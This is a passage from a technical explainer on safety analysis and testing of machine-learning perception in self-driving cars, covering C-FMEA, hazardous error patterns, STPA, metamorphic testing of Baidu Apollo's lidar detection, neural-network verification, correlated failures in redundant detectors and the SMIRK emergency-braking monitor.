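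Misses that persist from one image to the next are more dangerous than independent ones, even at the same average rate. The example car has 28 images in which to notice a person 25 metres ahead. If the detector independently misses that person in 2% of images, the chance of 28 misses in a row is effectively zero. If it instead misses one person in fifty in every image and always finds the rest, the average miss rate is still 2%, but the car fails to brake for one person in fifty. Combining several images therefore helps with independent misses but not with persistent ones. Real misses often persist, because whatever hides a person in one image usually still hides them a thirtieth of a second later. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that bad weather and partly hidden objects can delay detection as well as cause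 errors.

A bug in hand-written code can also affect every input that meets some condition, persist for as long as the condition lasts, and give no warning, so Salay and colleagues were right that such failures are not peculiar to ML. Their conclusion that the existing recommendations are enough is harder to accept, because "incorrect output" gives engineers no basis for choosing between lowering a threshold, adding a radar and collecting 5,000 more pictures of wheelchair users. Two of the three authors, Salay and Czarnecki, later developed methods that classify perception errors in much more detail.

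### Classification FMEA

The best-known adaptation is Classification FMEA, or C-FMEA, which Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published in 2019 as a safety analysis method for perceptual components. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. In his lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki presents it as one of a planned family, with other versions for object detection and for estimating quantities such as distance.

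C-FMEA starts with the classes the component can report. A network outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.48 for a pedestrian, 0.45 for a cyclist and 0.07 for background. The method replaces the endless possible combinations of probabilities with a small hierarchy of classes. In the slides' example, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" belong to a foreground class, and that class and "other" belong to "any". When the top probabilities are close, the component can report "pedestrian or cyclist", which is less precise than "pedestrian" but still true.

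The analyst next pairs every true class with every possible answer. Using a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes along one side and the answers along the other, ensures that no pair is skipped. Some cells contain misclassifications, where the answer is false, and others contain under-classifications, where the answer is true but vague. The difference matters because the rest of the car can respond to a vague answer, for example by slowing down, but has no indication that a definite answer is false.

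The analyst then determines what the car would do in each case under its driving policy, and rates the result for risk and lost progress. The table shows several cases from the slides, assuming a simple policy in which the car brakes for pedestrians in its path, slows down when the component's output is vague, and ignores background.

| True object | Answer | What the car does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
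| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Brakes | None |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian or cyclist | Slows down | A little risk |
| Pedestrian | Any | Slows down | Some risk |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Expects faster movement along the road | Some risk |
| Pedestrian | Other | Drives on | High risk |
| Statue | Pedestrian or cyclist | Slows down | Lost time |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Brakes | Lost time, and some risk from cars behind |
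| Cow | Other | Drives on | High risk |

The classification in the last row is correct. The hierarchy has no class for animals, so a cow counts as "other", and a car that ignores everything in that class will hit it. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, but an analyst can find it by tracing how each classification affects the car's behaviour. Rating lost progress is also sensible, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would miss no one but would keep the car from moving.

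The case study in the slides follows the same order. It first sets out the class hierarchy, the perception module and the driving policy, then rates departures from the policy for safety and progress, and finally rates the classification cases in the confusion matrix. This largely avoids the difficulty of analysing the network's parts, because the rows of the analysis are based on the network's possible outputs rather than its neurons.

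Mistakes in the labels carry over into the confusion matrix, though. If the annotators had marked every wheelchair user as background, C-FMEA would not count the detector's worst failure as a failure. The matrix also treats each image separately, so 28 misses of one person look the same as one miss each of 28 people.

### Patterns of errors and rates of crashes

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) addresses the second weakness. Its unit of analysis is the hazardous error pattern, which describes how large a component's errors must be, and how they must be spread over time, to make the vehicle behave dangerously. The paper uses these patterns to add detail to the hazard analysis in ISO 21448, which gives no concrete method for finding a component's insufficiencies.

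The analysis starts with the vehicle's behaviour and works backwards to perception. Engineers model a scene, such as a stationary car ahead, and the intended driving behaviour. Using guide words such as "no", "less" and "more", a technique from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), they list deviations such as no braking, or braking less or more than needed. They inject each deviation into the model to see when it leads to a crash. They then trace the dangerous deviations back through the design to find the weakest precondition, which is the least that must go wrong in perception to cause the deviation.

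For the example car, suppose the braking program ignores a person until the detector has found them in three consecutive images, a common sort of protection against false alarms. The car must start braking within 28 images. The hazardous error pattern is therefore any sequence of 28 images without three detections in a row, and it leads to some unexpected results:

| Detector | Images with a detection | Three in a row? | Result |
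|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every third image | 19 of 28 (68%) | Never | The car does not brake in time |
| Misses the first 15 images, then none | 13 of 28 (46%) | By image 18 | The car stops in time |

The detector with the better score can be the one that causes a crash. In simulation, researchers have also found sets of perception errors that score well on common metrics but still make a car break driving rules.

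Exact patterns can be hard to derive for a full driving system, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima allow conservative approximations. For example, preventing three detections in a row in 28 images takes at least nine misses, so engineers could treat any sequence with nine or more misses as hazardous. This rule catches every dangerous sequence, but it also rejects the harmless one in the table's second row. Finally, engineers set an upper limit on how often the pattern may occur, which gives the ML team a testable requirement.

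Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, address the occurrence rating. They criticise earlier safety cases for making claims about a car's crash rate and a detector's accuracy without showing how one affects the other. Their template, ISCaP, connects the two by splitting the crash rate into claims about how often a dangerous scenario arises, how often the detector produces a hazardous pattern of errors, and how often a crash results. It then splits the error rate by the conditions that affect perception, such as light.

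This is the calculation for the two towns with each number kept separate. Engineers change only the share of encounters at dusk when the car moves to the darker town, and remeasure only the miss rates when they retrain the detector. The template assumes that the rest of the system works as designed, and its result is only as complete as the list of conditions. If nobody separates pedestrians who use wheelchairs from those who walk, the miss rate for wheelchair users is hidden in an average here as well.

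### Analysing the training process

Another option is to analyse the process of developing the network, because each step, unlike a neuron, has a purpose that people can state. Carmakers already use process FMEA for manufacturing, where each row of the table is a step such as welding a joint. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving lorry developer Torc, applies this method to an eleven-step ML pipeline that begins with requesting and collecting data.

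In a row for the example, the step might be data collection, the failure mode that the recordings contain no wheelchair users, the cause that nobody requested any, and the effect that the detector has no examples of them to learn from. The check is a script that counts the images of each kind of person. This lets a conventional technique address wrong labels and missing data, and it suggests a repair. It gives little indication of how often the finished detector will fail, because two teams with the same flawless process may still train detectors with different miss rates.

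*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) keeps the analysis at the component level. Its example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists types of error with the underlying weaknesses, the causes of those weaknesses, and countermeasures for development and operation. The paper also recommends working backward from failures found in validation to their causes, and says projects will probably need both approaches.

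Working back from real failures helps with an old complaint about FMEA, that its results depend on who fills in the table. NASA's handbook calls FMEA of software time-consuming, tedious and dependent on the analyst's knowledge, and advises engineers to have designers review it as they go. The data-collection row above, for example, would be missing if nobody had thought of wheelchairs. Adee's thesis on highly automated driving adds that engineers generally treat a safety analysis as finished once they have written it, although driving conditions keep changing and may include some that no expert foresaw. An FMEA written before electric scooters became common would have no row for them, however careful the analysts were.

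### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control and not from broken parts. Engineers draw the controllers, sensors, actuators and people in a system and the commands that pass between them. They then look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. For the command "brake fully", the usual prompts give four:

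- The program does not brake when a person is in the car's path.
- It brakes when nobody is there and another car is close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

From each of these, engineers derive a constraint, such as "the car must not release the brakes while a person is in its path", and look for scenarios that would violate it. A scenario does not need to involve a faulty component. The detector may have missed the person, or it may have detected the person correctly while the program waited for a third image. The driver may also have stopped watching because the car had braked correctly for months. A parts-based FMEA of the detector would include only the missed detection.

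STPA therefore suits learning-enabled vehicles in one respect, because it doesn't require a network to have parts with separate functions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends it as a method that covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. The Qualcomm team used a cause tree for its own example, the car that wrongly offers hands-off driving beside a motorway. A cause tree starts with the hazard and branches into possible causes, and one branch led to a hidden learning problem in the perception system.

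STPA can establish that wrongly classifying the road as clear is dangerous, and a cause tree can attribute the error to training. But neither identifies whom the detector misses, such as wheelchair users at dusk, unless an analyst suggests them or a test finds them. STPA also doesn't rate how often a scenario will occur. This avoids invented ratings, but a team choosing between two repairs still needs measured rates.

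### Whether the analyses find the right hazards

The evidence for each of these methods is mainly argument and worked examples. Researchers have applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system, which is similar to the example car's emergency braking. Such a comparison can show which hazards one method lists and the other omits, but not whether the extra hazards matter, since they may never cause harm. In 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied the hazards and risks that come from the limitations of neural networks in driving. They proposed a workflow that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with an analysis of security threats.

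C-FMEA and STPA are clearly applicable to ML components, but their effectiveness is unknown, because none of this work compares an analysis with the failures that the same vehicles later had on the road. To start measuring it without waiting for crashes, a carmaker could withhold a set of failures found in road tests, have separate teams analyse the same detector by FMEA, C-FMEA and STPA, and count how many of those failures each team listed. Tables drafted by a language model would need the same check at least as much, because a model can fill hundreds of plausible rows in a minute, and a reviewer may not notice that a full table has no row for wheelchairs, for example.

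## Tests and proofs of stated properties: the Apollo lidar experiment and formal verification

Testers use failure analysis to decide which wrong outputs to worry about. To find those outputs automatically, they also need a rule that separates wrong outputs from right ones. Nobody can write a complete rule for a pedestrian detector, but developers can state properties that every correct output must have and search for inputs that make the detector violate them. For some networks, they can also try to prove that no such input exists.

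### Stating properties of a pedestrian detector

Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a precondition, which says which inputs it applies to, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs allowed for them. For a component *F*, this means that

for every input *I*, if *I* meets the precondition, then *I* and *F*(*I*) together meet the postcondition.

The rule "If the image is entirely black, return no boxes" is a partial specification because it allows any output for every other image. A complete specification would allow exactly one output for each input.

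Salay and Czarnecki describe two useful kinds of condition for a component that only classifies whether an object is a pedestrian. Anything that meets a sufficient condition is a pedestrian, and anything that fails a necessary condition is not. They also define invariants, which are changes to the input that must leave the output the same. If *g* is such a change, *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), where *F* is the component and *I* is the input.

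| Kind of property | Pedestrian example | Errors that a check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian | Missed people who fit the description |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall | False alarms on taller objects |
| Invariant | Moving the scene one pixel to the right does not change the answer | Answers that change when they should not |

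A person in a wheelchair is not standing, so a detector can miss every wheelchair user without violating the sufficient condition. The condition is also hard to check because a program would have to find the legs in the image, and "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a wire frame of connected parts, which software can fit to an image. But developers train such models partly on examples, so some of the original uncertainty comes back. Height is easier to check because a sensor can measure it without identifying the object.

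Invariants mostly avoid the grounding problem. A tester can check that a detector gives the same answer in dimmer light by darkening an image, without having to define a person. But like Scalpel's comparison of two frameworks, this check detects only inconsistency, so a detector that misses a wheelchair user in both images still passes.

### The Apollo lidar experiment

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing its outputs for related inputs. The rule that connects the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a search for "wheelchair" should return at least as many pages as a search for both "wheelchair" and "bicycle". A tester can check this without knowing how many pages each search should return.

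*Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (Zhou and Sun, 2019) applied the method to Apollo's lidar obstacle detection. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and each sweep produces a cloud of points called a frame. Apollo first uses a map to remove points outside the region of interest, which consists of roads and junctions. A neural network then identifies the obstacles among the remaining points, and another step draws boxes around them.

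The relation follows from Apollo's own description of the filter. If *O* is the set of obstacles found in a frame, and *O*′ is the set found after adding a few random points outside the region of interest, then

*O* ⊆ *O*′.

Every obstacle detected before the extra points are added must still be detected afterwards. The points could represent sensor noise or small particles in the air, and an insect 100 metres away should not prevent the system from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car.

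Zhou and Sun took their frames from a recording that Baidu's engineers made on the road in September 2017. They randomly chose three sets of 1,000 frames and added 10 points to each frame in the first set, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. They ran Apollo's software on each chosen frame with and without the extra points, for a total of 6,000 runs.

| Points added | Share of a typical frame's points | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
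|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

In one frame, 10 extra lidar points made a pedestrian on the road disappear from the results. In another, 1,000 extra points made three cars disappear. Objects disappeared in all four of Apollo's categories (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects).

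To keep the check simple, Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles instead of matching them one by one. If a pedestrian vanished and a false obstacle appeared elsewhere, the count stayed the same and the check passed, so the table may understate how often the relation failed. But some of the obstacles that vanished may have been false detections. They also reported no control in which they ran the same frames twice with nothing added, so random variation between runs could explain part of the 2.7%, though not the rise to 33.5%. Their test left out the software that tracks obstacles from one frame to the next, which might compensate when an obstacle is missed in a single frame.

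They reported the problem to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Nine days later the Apollo team confirmed that "It might happen" and suggested further training on altered copies of the data. The relation tests the filter and the network together, so it cannot show which one failed. Retraining is reasonable if the network is at fault, but the filter should have removed the extra points before they reached the network, leaving its input unchanged. If an error in the filter let the points through, correcting that ordinary code would remove the problem completely, while retraining might only make it rarer.

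The experiment is good evidence that metamorphic testing can find faults in real driving software without labelled data. It does not show how much the method reduces failures, because Zhou and Sun did not repeat the test on a repaired version.

Other lidar detectors are also sensitive to small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts* (2024) reports that random shifts of less than two centimetres changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, which probably comes from the same project, reports that removing as few as two points can noticeably worsen detection, and that the errors carried over into predictions of other road users' movements.

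### DeepTest and the problem of false alarms

DeepTest, which researchers at the University of Virginia and Columbia University published in 2018, had already applied the idea to camera images. They tested three networks that turn a photograph of the road into a steering angle. They altered the photographs to imitate different lighting, weather and lens distortion, and required about the same steering angle for each version. They also used neuron coverage, which later studies found to be a poor guide to failures. DeepTest found many images that led to wrong steering. Zhou and Sun pointed out that, unlike the Apollo software they tested, these networks came from a Udacity competition and not from real cars.

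Checking that two steering angles are "about the same" requires a tolerance. Suppose a network steers 2.0° to the left on a dry road and 2.4° on the same road with rain added. The 0.4° difference fails the test if the tolerance is 0.3° and passes if it is 0.5°. The tolerance must catch real errors without producing false alarms, and no specification defines what it should be.

Metamorphic relations about a whole car's behaviour depend even more on judgement. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to automate metamorphic testing of driving systems, and its developers asked people whether they agreed with the results. The percentages below are shares of all the cases they judged.

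| | People saw a violation | People saw none |
|---|---|---|
| The method reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| The method reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% |

About a third of the reported violations (14.8 out of 44.1) were false alarms by this standard, and the method missed 39% of the violations that people saw. However, the people did not agree well with each other either, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one disputed case, the relation required a car to slow down in snow, but people saw nothing wrong with how it drove. *AutoMT* attributes this to different driving habits.

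Zhou and Sun wrote that if software violates a metamorphic relation, it must be faulty. This is true only if every correct program satisfies the relation. Their own relation nearly meets that condition, because it follows from what Baidu said the filter does. The snow relation does not, because careful drivers may disagree about the right speed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) defends looser relations because a violation may still point to abnormal behaviour. That justifies using them to choose cases for human review, but a carmaker should not count every violation as a failure.

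Unfair tests are another source of false alarms. If a simulator puts a person two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, any car will hit them. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, automatically generated unexpected situations for Apollo, then used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided unfair tests by calculating positions and speeds from which a car could still respond safely and testing only those. They still found major defects in Apollo, Autoware and two other open-source driving systems.

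### Proving that no violation exists

Testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers. If each number can go up by one step of brightness, go down by one, or stay the same, there are 3⁸¹¹² versions of the image, far too many to test. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them at once.

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for an image *x* and a limit *ε* as

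for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* at every position *i*, the network gives *x*′ the same class as *x*.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar property using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust around *x* if the smallest margin within the limit is greater than zero.

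A simple way to attempt a proof is to replace each number with an interval and calculate the lowest and highest values it can reach. Suppose a network receives two pixels, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and has two neurons:

- neuron 1 = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- margin for "person" = neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 0.5

For the original image, the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.3 and the answer is "person". If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, *x*₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and *x*₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Neuron 1 adds them, so its output lies between 0.90 and 1.10. Neuron 2 subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁, so its output lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The margin is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10. Because this is positive, this single calculation proves that no change within the limit can alter the answer.

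| Limit *ε* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Calculated bounds on the margin | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0 to 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0 to 0.60 | −0.50 to 0.90 | −0.10 |

With a limit of 0.10, the network is still robust, but the proof fails because the lower bound combines the smallest output of neuron 1, which requires *x*₁ = 0.5, with the largest output of neuron 2, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7. The pixel can't have both values at once. With a limit of 0.20, the network is no longer robust. Pixels of 0.8 and 0.2 give a margin of −0.10, which changes the answer to "no person".

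Interval bounds give a negative lower bound in both cases, so on their own they cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. Tools with this weakness are called incomplete verifiers. They are fast, but they fail more often as networks get deeper or *ε* gets larger. Complete verifiers always reach the right answer if they have enough time. Many of them split the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's output is zero or positive. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce more than a million. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

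### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, describes each neuron's limits as linear formulas of its inputs instead of fixed numbers, which avoids much of the error in the two-neuron example. It then splits the cases that remain. The networks varied greatly in size:

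| Networks | Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic signs | Recognise German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| VGG-16 | Classify ordinary photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved its problems. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for the large VGG-16 network allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers' designers shrank the usual architecture to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

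Two sets of problems are close to driving. The traffic-sign set has 45 problems, made from three networks, three test images per network and five values of *ε*, with up to eight minutes allowed for each problem. The networks' weights and activations are mostly limited to +1 and −1, so they are simpler than the networks in most perception systems. The other set uses an object detector based on YOLOv2, but with a much smaller network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to check is that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is useful for emergency braking, but it does not require the detector to find every object in the image.

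A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, more than 760 times as many as an image in the YOLO problems. Verification can take hours even for small images. For networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cut the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5 by verifying groups of similar images together. Li and colleagues call verification of a complete driving system with its surroundings "virtually impossible". The limits may have moved a little since the 2025 competition. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled the next results for July 2026.

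### Errors in the verifiers

A proof of robustness can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools, the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false claim of robustness can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The competition penalises a wrong answer 15 times as heavily as it rewards a right one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

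Troxell and colleagues built networks that they could prove robust without using a verifier. In one method, they calculate the exact limit at which a network's answer can change, then set *ε* just below it. For the two-neuron network, that limit is 0.15. At *ε* = 0.149 the network is still robust, but its smallest margin is only 0.002, so a small rounding error could lead to the wrong verdict. They tested five leading verifiers and found a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular tools.

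Some tools also report results that are not proofs. SobolBox, which came seventh in 2025, samples many inputs and may report with high confidence that a property holds, although it has not checked every case. NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. These results can be useful evidence, but an assessor needs to know which kind of result a safety case relies on.

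### What a robustness proof leaves out

Even a flawless proof of robustness covers only images within *ε* of the test images the engineers chose and, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note, guarantees nothing about others. If the set contains no wheelchair users, the proofs do not cover them. A person in unusual clothing may also look too different from anyone in the set to be covered.

Fog usually falls outside the range as well. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 and fog has a brightness of 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the fog contributes 30% of the light that reaches the camera, the coat's value rises to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 88, a change of 48 steps. The vision transformer problems allow a change of one step. Even the shift in Salay and Czarnecki's proposed invariant, which moves a pedestrian one pixel to the right, can change a pixel at the edge of the coat by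 160 steps if the wall behind it has a value of 200.

Researchers can widen the range by adding a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a network generates the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The tools must prove that another network estimates the distance correctly for every image generated from a given range of those numbers. The proof covers changes that people would recognise, but only as the first network generates them, so if its fog is unrealistic, the proof does not cover real fog.

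A more basic problem is that a network can be robust and still be wrong. Under the definition that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use, a network that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly robust, because its output never changes. Troxell and colleagues' definition requires the output to be the correct class, but that class comes from human labels. If annotators labeled a wheelchair user as background, a verifier can prove that the detector will consistently classify that person as background.

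Proofs are more valuable for networks with a few inputs that engineers understand. The five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state what advice is acceptable over whole ranges of flight conditions. In a car, the three-input battery estimator that Skoglund and colleagues tested is a better candidate for proof than the pedestrian detector. To rule out dangerously low estimates, a carmaker could try to prove that, at normal currents and temperatures, the estimated charge never falls below a stated value when the voltage is above a stated level. Engineers could take both values from the battery's known behaviour, without labelled examples.

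## Backup models and runtime monitors: the SMIRK emergency-braking system

Tests and proofs leave some faults in a detector, so its designers also have to plan for wrong outputs on the road. For these faults, ISO 26262 recommends redundancy and graceful degradation, which means that the car keeps driving with reduced functions after a failure, for example at a lower speed. The car must first detect the failure, and for an ML component a runtime monitor usually does this. The monitor runs alongside the component and flags inputs or outputs for which the component should not be trusted.

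### When backups fail together

Take again the car with two pedestrian detectors that brakes if either finds a person. If each detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. For *p* = 1%:

| Correlation *r* | Pedestrians missed by both | Effectiveness of adding the second detector |
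|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 | 89% |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 330 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% |

The effectiveness is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so when *p* is small it depends almost entirely on the correlation, *r*. The correlations in the table are illustrative, but a carmaker can measure the correlation between its own detectors. If each detector misses 100 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, we would expect them to share one miss if their misses were independent. If they share 31, *r* is about 0.3.

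Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have no fault in common. Suppose both detect everyone by day and miss 2% of people at dusk, and half of all encounters happen at dusk. Each detector then misses 1% of people overall. Even if their misses at dusk are independent, 1 person in 5,000 is missed by both, twice the 1 in 10,000 you would get by multiplying the overall miss rates.

Hand-written programs have the same problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each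 program on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program failed on 323 inputs, and another, from the other university, failed on all of them. The second program would have been useless as a backup for the first, although it was right on more than 99.9% of the million tests.

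Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Two networks trained on the same images have a more obvious reason to fail together, which is their shared training data.

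Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They rejected the assumption that redundancy improves reliability as much as it would if failures were independent, but they did not reject redundancy itself. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

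Engineers can also use a second program to detect errors. Knight and Leveson described how two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, with the signals turning red whenever the programs' outputs differed. A car has no equally safe response, because needless braking is also a hazard.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator, and described it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its ML component. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 pieces of evidence, from requirements to test logs.

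SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar finds an object, and a program calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, the process continues.
2. YOLOv5s, a network with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. Hand-written rules reject physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
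5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learns from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004. For example, if the autoencoder rebuilds two pixels of 0.60 and 0.40 as 0.58 and 0.43, the error is 0.00065 and SMIRK accepts the detection. If it rebuilds both as 0.50, the error is 0.01 and SMIRK does not brake.

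The monitor runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot start it when the network misses someone. The team chose this design because its hazard analysis concluded that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking, which the team calls ghost braking.

The team chose the monitor's settings by trial and error. When they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog but not a strange object, because the background outweighed the object. They got the best results by stretching the contents of the detection box to a standard shape. The monitor still worked badly at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also made SMIRK keep rejecting any object it has rejected once, whatever later images contain. This prevents a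 rejected traffic cone from triggering the brakes later, but if the object is a person, one wrong rejection prevents braking for the rest of the encounter.

### What the monitor gained and lost

The team kept the operational design domain as small as possible. SMIRK operates at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. None of the simulator's eight human figures was a wheelchair user, so SMIRK's results do not apply to the wheelchair user at dusk.

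The development data contained three of the figures (two men and a woman in casual or business clothes) and a cylinder as an example of a non-person. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network then tested it on a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which were in the development data. The results below come from these verification images.

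| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

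SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false positives without the monitor. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system with the monitor met every requirement, but the result in the last row depends on which limit applies. That row's requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK with the monitor meets only the 3% limit. This requirement concerns clusters of misses, the danger that hazardous error patterns describe.

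Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. By the formula used earlier, its effectiveness was 93% against false positives and about −1,300% against misses, where a negative value means it made the failure more common. The limits of 7% and 3% were loose enough to allow this fourteenfold increase in misses.

The construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, accounted for 92% of the misses the monitor added. Over all distances, it added 2,546 misses of him, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The detector alone missed him in 0.08% of the images that showed him, while the system with the monitor missed him in 3.8%. The monitor rejected correct detections of him, probably because he looked least like the three people in the autoencoder's training images.

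This problem did not show up on the developers' own test set, which contained two other figures, in casual and business clothes. On that set, the monitor removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and only 20 correct detections. On the verification images, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections. The share of its rejections that were justified fell from 96% to 10% when the people changed.

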